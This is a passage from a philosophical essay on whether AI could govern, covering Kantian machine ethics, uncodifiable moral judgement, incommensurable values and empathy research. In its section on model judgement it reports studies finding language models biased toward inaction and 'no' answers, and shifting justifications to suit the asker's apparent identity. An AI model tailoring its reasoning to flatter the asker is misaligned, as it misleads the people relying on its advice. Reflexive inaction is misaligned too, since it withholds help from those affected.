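4. So I must claim a right to them, meaning that other people ought not to take them away.
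5. My ground for this claim is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must grant them the same right.

The last step is a straightforward demand for consistency. Critics mostly attack step 4. A ruthless egoist needs his freedom and will fight to keep it, but he can say so without claiming that others *ought* to leave him alone. To be consistent, he then has to admit only that other people need their freedom too.

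According to both arguments, someone who is already deciding what to do can't avoid certain commitments. Neither argument contradicts Russell's theorem, because both start from that person's point of view rather than from facts that an uninvolved observer could record. If either argument worked, it would greatly help AI government, because designers could build in a value premise that no citizen could consistently reject.

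It would leave a lot undecided, though. One health board might act on the maxim of moving money to wherever it saves the most lives, and another on the maxim of keeping emergency care within everyone's reach. A person could will either maxim as a universal law, and neither board denies that patients have a right to well-being.

### Programming Kant

Kant's test looks attractive to programmers because it is formal. It contains no list of forbidden acts, so nobody would have to write down every moral rule in advance. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Thomas Powers (2006) examined three ways of understanding what a machine that applied the test would do.

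The simplest way to derive values from logic is to check for consistency. A program takes a maxim, assumes that everybody acts on it, and looks for a contradiction. It then classes the act as forbidden, permitted or obligatory. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers warns that this test may be vacuous, because it might rule out only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. For example, "Everybody who needs money makes false promises to get it" describes a dreadful state of affairs, but not a contradiction. To derive one, the program also needs the premises that lenders remember, that they talk to one another and that people don't lend to those they distrust.

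So Powers considered adding commonsense reasoning. This calls for non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel a previously reasonable conclusion. For example, a program might infer that a clinic is open because it's Tuesday, then withdraw that conclusion when told that this Tuesday is a public holiday. A program with enough common sense could infer that universal lying would destroy lending, but it would still need a way to choose which description of the act to test. "I will make false promises when I need money" fails, but "I will make a false promise to a lender called Smith, on a Tuesday, when I need exactly €312" might pass, because so few people could act on it that lenders would hardly notice.

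On Powers's remaining reading, moral deliberation resembles revising beliefs. The machine compares a new maxim with its existing commitments and adjusts them until they fit together. This is closer to how thoughtful people reason, but somebody must supply the initial commitments, and two machines that start with different ones could disagree even if each is perfectly coherent.

Programmers have since built working versions. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) describes a system that uses the theorem prover Isabelle. It writes obligations as O{A|B}, meaning that A is obligatory in circumstances B, and searches for a proof of a moral claim or a counterexample to it. The paper tests whether the system's answers match what the philosophical literature says Kantian ethics should imply, and reports that it did better than two earlier attempts. People can inspect each proof, which they can't do with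 the inner workings of a language model. But the system includes the categorical imperative as an axiom, so it works out what follows from Kant's law without proving the law itself.

Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu argues that the categorical imperative could usefully guide an AI system even if the system is not a moral agent in Kant's sense. If a parliament agreed, it would be choosing Kant's ethics over rival theories, and a utilitarian opposition would want reasons for that choice.

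### What logic can do with a value premise

Once people grant a value premise, logic can do a great deal. It can draw out consequences that they had not noticed. Suppose a health authority commits itself to emergency care within 30 minutes for every resident, and there is no way to provide this in the valley except by keeping the hospital open. In deontic logic:

- O(care within 30 minutes)
- In every possible world with care within 30 minutes, the hospital is open.
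- Therefore O(the hospital is open)

The first line holds in every ideal world, and the second implies that the hospital is open in each of those worlds. The conclusion contains an "ought" because the premises contain one.

Logic can also show that commitments conflict. If the same authority has a rule that no emergency department may stay open with fewer than 10,000 patients a year, and the valley's has 8,000, then the hospital ought to be open and ought to be closed. The authority has to change at least one of its rules, though logic does not determine which. Finding the conflict before the rules take effect would still prevent a good deal of trouble, and a program could search thousands of pages of regulations for similar conflicts.

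Past decisions can conflict in the same way. Suppose a board closed one rural hospital at a cost of two local deaths a year, to prevent three in the city. It then kept another one open, although closing it would have cost four local deaths and prevented seven in the city. If *w* is again the weight of a local death relative to one in the city, and deaths are all that the board cares about, the closure makes sense only if

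2*w* < 3, so *w* < 1.5

and the decision to keep the other hospital makes sense only if

4*w* > 7, so *w* > 1.75.

No value of *w* satisfies both. The board may have a good explanation, perhaps that the second valley is much poorer. If so, it has found an unstated value premise, and people in other poor valleys will expect it to apply to them too. If it has no explanation, it made at least one mistake by any standard of this kind.

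Hume wrote about the limits of reason, but he allowed it a similar role. He pointed out that people lose a desire as soon as they discover that it rests on a false belief. An AI that only corrected false beliefs and exposed inconsistencies would improve most parliaments, and it could do this as an adviser.

### The gap applies to people too

The is–ought gap applies to people as well as machines, though critics sometimes use it as if it showed that machines in particular can't handle values. Hume was writing about arguments made by people, and Russell's proof doesn't depend on who is reasoning. A minister who had all the facts about the valley but no value premise could no more deduce what to do than a computer could. She gets her value premises from her upbringing, party, experience or feelings, rather than by deducing them from facts.

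A machine can also have value premises, whether programmers write them in, citizens vote on them or a language model absorbs them from its training text. So the gap refutes the claim that an AI could govern by logic and data alone, but not the claim that it could govern with premises people had given it. To refute the second claim, a critic needs a further argument, for example that nobody can state the premises fully enough, that a judge needs feelings to apply them, or that the wrong people would choose them.

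### If moral claims are true, and if they express attitudes

As Pigden explains, the gap doesn't show that values are mere opinion, because a claim can be true without following from a particular kind of evidence. Russell proves several other barriers by the same method. For example, no set of statements about particular things entails a general law, and no set of statements about the past entails what will happen tomorrow. Pigden points out that nobody takes such a barrier to show that claims about the future are neither true nor false.

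Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Many also hold that moral facts depend on ordinary ones, so that two hospitals alike in every factual respect can't differ in whether they ought to close. Even so, as Pigden notes, logic alone can't derive a duty from facts, because the statement that connects the two is not a truth of logic. But if realism is correct, one of two disagreeing health boards may be wrong about how much a death in the valley counts, and a machine that reasons better than people might find out which.

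The machine's answer would be hard to check. When a program predicts that a prisoner will reoffend, people can wait and see whether he does. When it proves a theorem, mathematicians can check each step from axioms they already accept. But if a machine produced a new moral claim that most citizens found repugnant, people would have no agreed test for telling a discovery from a fault in its training, and realism doesn't provide one.

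Expressivists hold that moral claims do not describe facts at all. On their view, someone who says that closing the hospital is wrong expresses disapproval of closing it, rather as a groan expresses pain. Hume is an ancestor of this view. He invited readers to examine a wilful murder from every side, and said that they would never find the vice until they looked inside themselves and found "a sentiment of disapprobation". (Taken literally, his words make a moral judgement a report *about* one's feelings, which is slightly different from an expression of them.)

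Expressivism creates a puzzle about logic. "If closing the hospital is wrong, the board should resign" expresses no disapproval of closing it, since someone undecided can say it. But together with "closing the hospital is wrong", it seems to entail that the board should resign. Expressivists need to explain how attitudes can stand in such relations, because otherwise nobody could accuse a board of contradicting itself about values. They have proposed various accounts of consistency between attitudes.

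If expressivism is correct, there are no moral facts for a machine to be an expert on. A system without attitudes would express none when it called a policy wrong, although it might accurately reflect the attitudes of the people whose writing it learned from. It could still tell two boards what each option would lead to, and show each board where its own attitudes conflict. Even then, the boards might disagree about the valley without either being mistaken about anything.

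## Whether values can be written as rules or put on one scale

The objection's second claim is that even if a society had settled all its moral disagreements, nobody could build the results into an AI, because values can't be written as rules or put on one scale.

### Ross's unranked duties

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, being just, helping people and not harming them. He called them prima facie duties. Each always counts in favour of an act, but another duty may outweigh it in a particular case. Ross thought no fixed ranking determines which duty outweighs the others.

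Suppose a government has promised a town a bypass and set the money aside. Then an epidemic begins, and the same money would buy vaccines that save hundreds of people. Most people would say the town must wait. Now suppose there is no epidemic, but a bypass somewhere else would do slightly more good. Most people would say the government should keep its promise. So neither keeping promises nor helping people always takes priority. Ross gave a numerical example of the second case. If keeping a promise to one person produced 1,000 units of good, and breaking it to help another produced 1,001, he thought it would still be right to keep it.

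A promise seems to weigh more if it was made in a treaty than in a remark at a rally, and more again if families bought houses because of it. A programmer could give every promise the same weight, but that would ignore these differences. At 200 units, for example, the government would break its promise for the vaccines and keep it in the other case, whatever kind of promise it was. Ross thought people can only study each situation until they form a "considered opinion (it is never more)".

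Machine Ethics, a long-running project, tries to extract the weights from cases instead. It collects cases on which people agree, identifies the duties involved, and derives a principle that balances those duties when they conflict. This is a sensible approach for a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. It is less promising for politics, because people disagree about the decisions that most need a principle, so the project has no cases to learn from there.

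The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes Ross as accepting general principles about which considerations count, but not about what to do overall. A machine could therefore hold Ross's list of principles and lack only a rule for choosing between them.

### McDowell and the rule that keeps needing exceptions

McDowell (1979) went further in *Virtue and Reason*, where he called it quite implausible that anyone could codify a reasonably adult moral outlook. He wrote that however carefully someone drafted the rules, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". He thought this could happen even if the drafter had not changed her mind, because no formula could capture her view.

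Suppose a council stops paying a tenant's housing benefit after 13 weeks away from home, because it doesn't want to pay for empty flats. A woman then spends four months in hospital after a car crash, so the council adds an exception for hospital patients. Next, a man goes to look after his dead sister's children, and another tenant books himself into a private clinic in Spain to avoid losing the flat. After a few years of such cases, the council adds "or on other compassionate grounds". That clause works well, but only because the officials who apply it already know what compassion requires, so they still have to make the judgment that the rules were meant to spell out.

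McDowell explained what such officials have in terms of noticing. A person hears that a friend is in trouble, and misses an enjoyable party to comfort him. The party and the friend both give her reasons to act, and she shows her view of how to live by which fact she sees as important. McDowell didn't think she could get this from a ranking of concerns drawn up in advance. He also didn't think that a good person always weighs one reason against another. Sometimes a consideration that would matter elsewhere carries no weight at all, because the other reason *silences* it, as McDowell put it. If a minister is deciding whether to deport someone, the fact that a newspaper would enjoy it should carry no weight.

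McDowell expected readers to object that without a rule there can be no consistency, only a series of hunches. He answered with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil told to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8, and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Every step up to 1000 fit his odd understanding of the instruction. McDowell concluded that even in arithmetic, people agree because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If that is enough for arithmetic, people can't dismiss it as too weak a basis for judging what is kind.

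His argument shows that judgement without a complete rulebook can still be rational, but it doesn't quite show that such a rulebook is impossible. That claim depends on the reader agreeing that exceptions will always turn up, and a stubborn drafter can reply that the council stopped too early.

### Dancy and reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy went further than Ross or McDowell. Ross thought a promise always gives some reason to keep it. Dancy holds that any consideration may count for an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third, a view he calls holism about reasons.

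For example, the pleasure a park would give many people is a reason to build it, but the pleasure many people would get from watching a public flogging seems to count against holding one. A government that has signed a treaty normally has a reason to honour it, but perhaps none at all if it signed under threat from a foreign army. A Harvard seminar handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), collects Dancy's own versions of such cases, including one about a borrowed book. The borrower normally has a reason to return the book to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library.

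The handout also gives what seems to be the best reply, that Dancy has stated only part of each reason. The full reason for honouring the treaty is that the government signed it *freely*, and the full reason for returning the book is that the lender *rightfully* owns it. Stated in full, each reason always favours the same action. Dancy answers that the list of conditions will keep growing until it includes every fact about the case, which would make it useless as a rule. According to the handout, this is doubtful because it is hard to think of more than three or four conditions for any of his examples.

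A program could easily check four conditions, so holism alone is not much of an obstacle to government by machine. A programmer could even write a rule that pleasure counts in favour of a policy unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering. But as with "compassionate", people who know all the facts can disagree about whether "freely" or "rightfully" applies. They disagree, for example, about whether a poor country signs a trade deal freely if it signs to avoid bankruptcy.

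### Rules that are good enough

Governments may still have good reason to use rules. The encyclopedia distinguishes principles that explain why an act is right from principles that guide people towards right acts. For example, "buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is useless as advice, whereas "have a diversified portfolio" is good advice. A 13-week limit doesn't explain when a tenant deserves help, but it may be a better guide than letting each official decide, because tenants can plan around it and officials can't bend it to favour their relatives.

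A government might reasonably accept a rule that goes wrong in one case out of a hundred, provided somebody can correct the error. In bioethics, supporters of general principles such as respecting patients' choices have tried to reduce such errors by *specifying* the principles, which means spelling out in increasing detail when each applies. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* defends the view that this work can never be finished. If that is right, an AI technocracy that ran on written rules would always need an appeals office that did not run on the same rules.

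### A hospital or a school

The other version of the claim is that values can't be measured on one scale. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the lecture quoted in the first section, Isaiah Berlin argued for a view known as value pluralism: people pursue many ultimate ends, these ends conflict, and no perfect society could combine them all. Berlin insisted that "liberty is liberty, not equality or fairness". A state that reduces poverty by restricting its citizens' freedom may be doing the right thing, but its citizens have still lost some freedom and haven't gained a better kind of freedom in exchange.

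Two values can conflict and still be measured on a common scale. A family that can't afford both a holiday and a new roof may still be able to say how much each is worth to them. Showing that two values are incommensurable requires a further argument, and Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have each used one about small improvements.

Suppose a growing town has a grant that will pay for a hospital or a secondary school, but not both. The councillors study the plans for months. They don't think the hospital is better, and they don't think the school is better. It is tempting to conclude that the two are equally good. Then the builder offers a slightly better scanner for the hospital at no extra cost. If the two options had been exactly equal, this should settle it, just as a feather tips a perfectly balanced scale. But the councillors still don't think that the hospital is better than the school. Step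 by step:

1. Neither the hospital nor the school is better than the other.
2. The hospital with the better scanner is better than the original hospital.
3. The hospital with the better scanner is not better than the school.
4. If the original hospital and the school were equally good, anything better than the hospital would be better than the school.
5. So they are not equally good.

No single set of numbers can reproduce this pattern. If the hospital and the school both score 70, and the scanner adds any points, the hospital with the scanner scores higher than the school.

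Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. In his view, the town can use reason to rule out bad choices, such as spending the grant on a statue of the mayor, and is then free to pick from the rest. Chang thinks the options are comparable, but in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Her argument starts with a school that has no science teachers and a leaking roof. The hospital is clearly better than that. If the school were improved a little at a time until it became the one in the councillors' plans, it would be odd for one small improvement to suddenly make the two impossible to compare. So the hospital and the planned school are comparable, and since neither is better and they aren't equal, some other relation must hold between them.

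The reasoning in that last argument may also lead to false conclusions. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Some philosophers, notably John Broome, think the puzzle comes from vagueness, because "better than" has no sharp boundary. Others suspect that it comes from ignorance. Perhaps the school is slightly better and the councillors can't tell, in which case premise 1 is false. Supporters of AI government should hope that ignorance is the explanation, because a better judge might then know the answer.

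Whichever explanation is right, a program that gives each option one number will treat the town's decision as easier than it is. It will pick the hospital because of the scanner. A programmer can avoid this by using a range of weights. In an invented example, the value of each option is

value = health score + (*e* × education score)

and the council accepts that any *e* between 0.8 and 1.25 is reasonable.

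| | Health | Education | Value if *e* = 0.8 | Value if *e* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 8 | 2 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| Hospital with better scanner | 8.3 | 2 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| School | 3 | 7 | 8.6 | 11.75 |

The better scanner improves the hospital at every weight, but neither version of the hospital beats the school at every weight. The program can then report that the answer depends on which reasonable weight is used, and return the choice to the town. This method only imitates parity, and someone had to choose 0.8 and 1.25. But it shows that a program can still work with incommensurable values, though it can't always decide between options without picking a weight that nobody gave it.

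### What a life costs

However, governments routinely put very different things on one scale. When the US Department of Transportation decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost, it uses a figure called the value of a statistical life, which was $13.7 million for 2024.

The department doesn't get this by asking what anyone's life is worth. It starts from studies of wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than similar safe ones, and economists estimate how much more, after allowing for differences in education, industry and so on. Then

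value of a statistical life = extra pay / extra risk of death

Suppose workers accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year for another $1,370 in pay. Among 10,000 workers, one extra death is likely, and together they receive $13.7 million for the risk. The department averaged nine wage studies to get a starting figure for the value of a life, which it updates for inflation and rising incomes. By this measure, a crash barrier that costs $20 million and will probably save two lives is worth building, because two lives count as $27.4 million.

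Many people find it repellent to put values on one scale, but refusing to do so can lead to avoidable deaths. If one ministry spends $50 million for each life it saves and another spends $2 million, moving $50 million from the first to the second would lose one life and save 25. Nobody would notice this without some common measure.

A critic can accept that argument and still deny that the scale measures anything that existed beforehand. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, or may have no other offers. Poorer workers accept less money for the same risk, so a purely economic calculation would value their lives less. The department rightly applies one figure to everybody, but this is a decision about equality and doesn't come from the wage data. Britain, which based its figure on surveys, uses only about £2 million. The two governments have adopted different exchange rates between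 money and lives, since it is hard to believe that British lives are worth so much less or that either government measured wrongly.

The figure is also meant for small risks spread over many people. It doesn't measure how much money would justify closing a newspaper or letting one identified miner die underground. Valuing lives therefore shows that governments can create a common scale for some purposes, and often should, but not that every choice has a correct exchange rate between values for a machine to discover.

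### From uncodifiable judgement to a case against machines

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, turned the claim about rules into an argument against letting machines decide. They were writing about weapons that choose their own targets. John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), sets out the argument, which needs only small changes to apply to government:

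1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine can't exercise moral judgement.

They support the second premise with McDowell and Dancy, among others. The first rests on the idea that programmers must give a computer explicit instructions, and on Hubert Dreyfus's argument that such instructions can never contain all the unspoken knowledge people use. They present this as a limit in principle, so if they are right, it will hold for every future machine and not just for those of 2015. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, note that the decisions people will hand to machines include how to distribute benefits and burdens, which covers much of politics.

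Even if the argument succeeds, a machine without moral judgement might do less harm than a person with it. Purves and colleagues concede that machines may make fewer mistakes about the facts and in carrying out decisions. In Danaher's illustration, a conscientious soldier picks a wrong target 20% of the time and a machine 5%. Similarly, if benefits officials wrongly refused 20% of claims and a program wrongly refused 5%, most claimants would want the program, even without moral judgement.

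Purves and colleagues reply that soldiers must also act for the right reasons, and that a machine can't. They regard this as a strong objection that other considerations could outweigh. The objection also relies on the ethics of war, where a fighter's intentions have traditionally mattered. It is much less obvious that a pensioner is wronged when a system with no intentions pays her the correct pension.

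### Learning from cases

The first premise is the weak point. Philosophical Disquisitions objected in 2015 that a programmer can have a machine work out its own principles from a large set of sample cases instead of giving it a list.

AI research has faced this problem before. According to St George's House's *The 2023 Elson Ethics Lecture* (2023), the older, rule-based approach had stalled by the late 1980s because it was too rigid for tasks such as translation and recognising objects. Nobody could write down what makes a picture a picture of a cat, for example. Machine learning got round this by training programs on millions of pictures, and computers now recognise cats very well even though no one can state the rules for doing so.

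A language model learns about morality from advice columns, court judgments, novels and many arguments between strangers, much as McDowell says human pupils learn. They see what to do in a few cases, hear some talk about why, and go on to new cases without anyone stating a universal principle. Dancy suggested that neural networks might help explain how people could classify situations without principles, although *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses experiments with simple networks to raise doubts about that. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect and respond to the features that matter, a description that doesn't require a set of rules.

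A trained network is in a sense still a set of rules, since a computer runs it by doing arithmetic. But "not codifiable" has two meanings. It may mean that no rules *a person could write or read* capture moral judgement, which is what the council's housing rules suggest. Or it may mean that no process a computer could run would ever match moral judgement, however long and unreadable the process was. Only the second claim would rule out a language model, and McDowell's and Dancy's examples don't establish it. Philosophers on both sides generally agree that a gigantic list pairing every possible situation with a verdict wouldn't count as a moral principle, because it would explain nothing. Something like that list might satisfy an engineer, but it wouldn't satisfy citizens who wanted to know why they had lost their benefit.

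So the argument of Purves and colleagues fails as a proof. But McDowell has a better objection to the machine. He thought that pupils can go on correctly from so few examples because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers. A model has far more of the texts this way of life produced than any child reads, but it does not share the life itself. It might be like the pupil who matches everyone else up to 1000 and then writes 1004. People can test whether it is.

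### How good the models' judgement is

Supporters most often cite a result from *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025). In the first of two studies, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly higher than those of ordinary Americans. In the second, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", Appiah's *New York Times* column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

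That is impressive for a system that nobody gave a moral code. But the study measured how good the advice seemed to raters, who could give wrong advice a high score if they preferred it. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which 299 American adults, who didn't know which answers came from a machine, rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above people's on almost every measure. In reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* points out that undergraduates had written the human answers, and argues that the model's style explains its advantage.

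Checking a model's verdicts against people's verdicts doesn't solve the problem either. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues by analogy that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would not be good at arithmetic, because it would reproduce their mistakes. The paper therefore tested the steps that lead to a verdict, such as picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, and noticing when more information is needed. It compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard short moral stories, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. When the relevant features were mixed in with many irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse.

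This is the ability to see which fact matters, which McDowell thought no set of rules could supply. Government needs it because a minister has to find the relevant facts in a long file, rather than in a paragraph that lists only the deaths, the journeys and the cost. The fact that the only road out of a valley floods every winter might be on page 212 of 400.

There is also evidence that models' answers depend on how a question is worded. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to 22 realistic dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. When breaking a moral rule would bring more benefit than harm, the models had a stronger preference than the people for doing nothing. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no", so they changed their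 advice when the question was reversed. A third study, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas taken from an internet forum.

A leaning like that would be disastrous for a health authority. Such a model may say no when asked whether to close the hospital, and also say no when asked whether to keep it open. These answers contradict each other, so no value premise could justify both. The study traced the biases to the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, which suggests that different training could reduce them.

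Other inconsistencies are harder to spot. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research which found that models' judgements about particular cases did not always match the principles they endorsed in general, and that models changed their justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking. Models have nonetheless learned something about morality. The same review reports that larger models match human moral and political values more closely, and that researchers can identify moral categories from a model's internal activity.

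Most of these tests used models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may well do better. People are also inconsistent, and many voters endorse equal treatment in general but make an exception for their own street. Some of the models' faults have simple remedies. For example, an authority could ask the same question in twenty different wordings and send the decision to a person whenever the answer changed.

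That would catch contradictions, but not a model that gave the same wrong answer twenty times. Researchers can catch a repeated error where people agree on the right answer, but not in a case like the hospital and the school, where the councillors studied the choice for months and still could not say that either was better.

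## What empathy contributes to political judgement

The objection's third claim is that a program is disqualified from political judgement because a judge that has never suffered can't properly weigh suffering, however good its data and rules are. The councillors choosing between a hospital and a school have all been ill at some time, and several have probably sat up with a sick child, but no program has done either.

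The claim is hard to assess without distinguishing the three abilities that the word "empathy" covers, which don't always occur together. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, as when an official realises that an old man in the valley who says he'll "manage" without the hospital is frightened. Affective empathy is feeling something of what he feels, so that his fear makes her uneasy too. Compassion is caring how things go for him and wanting them to go better. A confidence trickster has plenty of cognitive empathy but no compassion. A nurse can have compassion for a screaming toddler without sharing any of the toddler's panic, and this probably makes her a better nurse.

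A political decision might need these abilities for four different jobs:

- **Noticing a harm.** Somebody has to realise that closing the hospital means women in labour crossing an icy pass at night. This mostly takes cognitive empathy.
- **Weighing it.** Somebody has to judge how bad that is compared with three deaths from stroke. People who make the third claim usually think this takes affective empathy.
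- **Being moved to act.** An official can know about a harm, agree that it is serious, and do nothing. Compassion is what normally prevents this.
- **Making people feel heard.** The valley's residents may want someone to understand what they are losing, even if the hospital closes anyway.

### Sympathy in Hume and Smith

Hume thought other people's welfare matters to us because their feelings spread to us. He compared people to strings wound equally tight, where the movement of one passes to the rest. On his account, a minister who reads that the residents of a valley are afraid forms an idea of their fear, and the idea becomes vivid enough to make her faintly afraid herself. Without this, she would know about their fear but not be moved by it. Hume thought reason alone could not give us goals, so he needed sympathy to explain why anyone would take a stranger's side.

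Smith put more weight on imagination. He said that people picture themselves in someone else's position, so they can feel for a person who feels no distress himself, such as a man who has lost his reason and is laughing and singing. This is useful in government because many of the people a policy affects are too young, too ill or too badly informed to complain.

Hume and Smith both knew that sympathy favours whoever is nearest, and neither thought that uncorrected sympathy should decide anything by itself. Hume said that people correct for this bias, much as they allow for distance when judging the size of a house. Smith's correction was to imagine how an impartial spectator would judge the matter.

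### Patients who reason well and choose badly

The neurologist Antonio Damasio gave the argument a medical basis in *Descartes' Error* (1994). His patient Elliot had been a successful businessman until surgeons removed a brain tumour, along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Elliot's intelligence and memory remained good. He could list several ways to handle an awkward social situation and predict where each would lead, and he did well on a test of moral reasoning. But after producing plenty of options in one exercise, he said he still wouldn't know what to do. He made terrible decisions that lost him his job, his savings and two marriages. He also told Damasio that subjects which used to move him strongly no longer did.

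Damasio concluded that gut feelings normally mark some options as bad before a person starts to reason, leaving few enough to think through. When he offered one of his patients two dates for an appointment, the man spent nearly half an hour comparing them, considering the weather and his other engagements, until Damasio told him to take the second one.

This is good evidence that people need feelings to make decisions, but it doesn't show that anything that makes decisions needs them. Elliot seems to have lost whatever made one option count for more than another. In a program that calculates, a weight such as *w* makes one option count for more. Without a value for *w*, the program would be stuck much as Elliot was, but its designers can supply one.

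In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs and colleagues (2007) tested the moral judgement of six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps process emotion. The patients answered most questions as other people did. But they were much more likely than the comparison groups to approve of personally doing something horrible to save more lives, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find a group of villagers.

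Later research fits this pattern fairly well. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of patients with brain damage, reports that people with ventromedial damage reach such verdicts faster than others and show less of the usual sign of arousal in their skin. They also tend to judge acts by results and overlook intentions. Someone who judges this way will treat a failed poisoning too leniently and an honest accident too harshly, which would be a serious fault in a judge or a minister.

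Other results make it harder to think of these patients as people without emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about the money would accept any offer above zero. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the same kind of patients refuse unfair offers *more* often than other people do, apparently out of anger. It adds that the players were winning and losing real money, whereas nobody knows what the patients would really do with a crying baby. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage to a different area, the hippocampus, rejected harming one person to save several more often than healthy people did. Those patients also showed stronger arousal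 than usual. Emotion does seem to make people less willing to cause harm with their own hands, but it isn't obvious that more emotion improves their judgement.

The main difficulty with using this research against machines is that the experiment shows that a loss of feeling changes which value premise a person acts on, but it can't show which premise is right. Many philosophers think that smothering the baby is the right choice, because otherwise the soldiers will kill the baby and everyone else. If they are correct, the patients judged better than the healthy volunteers. A health board made up of such patients might simply be quicker to close the valley hospital.

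Language models also behave differently from the patients. Those that Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested were more reluctant than people to break a moral rule for a greater benefit.

The comparison with children is more worrying. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage to these areas before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour and an inability to learn from repeated mistakes. People may need feelings to acquire a moral sense, and adults who lose those feelings later may get by partly on what they have already learned. If so, a language model, which never had the feelings, could acquire a moral sense only if text were an adequate substitute.

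### Weizenbaum and the decisions computers should not make

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum came to the question through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. If someone typed that she was unhappy, it might ask whether she had come because she was unhappy. The program understood nothing, yet Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists suggested that programs like it could treat patients.

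Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not hand certain decisions to computers. He quoted John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing".

Weizenbaum gave two replies. The first was that judges know things nobody can put into words, because they have bodies, were once helpless children, and will die. A computer's intelligence would have a different history and would always be alien to human concerns. The second was that even if a computer could produce the same verdicts as a judge, it would be obscene to put one in a role that calls for respect, understanding and love between people.

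Weizenbaum's first reply looks rather weak now that language models, which learned about grief from text, can say fairly accurately how a bereaved person is likely to feel. The models may still be missing something, but Weizenbaum would need to say which mistakes this leads to. His second reply doesn't depend on the state of the technology, so no test result can refute it. It is also difficult to apply, because he offers little help with the many decisions that fall between working out a pension, which doesn't call for love, and sentencing a teenager, which perhaps does. McCarthy called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review.

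### The case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks affective empathy makes political judgement worse. In *Against Empathy* (2016) he compares it to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He describes an experiment by Daniel Batson about Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness, on a waiting list for treatment. Participants could move her ahead of children who had been waiting longer or needed the treatment more. About a third of those told to be objective moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

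The valley hospital would produce the same effect. If it closes and a farmer called Tom dies on the road to the city, his widow will be on the evening news. If it stays open, three stroke patients in the city will die whom a new unit would have saved, but nobody will ever know which three. A minister who relies on affective empathy will feel for Tom's widow, because she cannot identify the stroke patients or their families.

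Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) measured this preference in dollars in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on a university campus $5 to fill in a survey about technology, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had statistics about millions of people facing hunger in Africa, while others had a photograph and a short description of one little girl.

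| What the donors read | Average gift out of $5 |
|---|---|
| The girl | $2.38 |
| The statistics | $1.14 |
| The girl and the statistics | $1.43 |

Adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced what people gave, although the statistics showed that the need was greater. In another of the experiments, people gave $2.83 to the girl and $1.17 in response to the statistics. When donors were told that people usually give more to one specific victim, gifts to the girl fell to $1.36 and gifts prompted by the statistics barely moved, at $1.26, so donors became more consistent by giving less to the girl. People also gave less to the girl after doing arithmetic than after thinking about feelings, but this made no significant difference to gifts prompted by the statistics.

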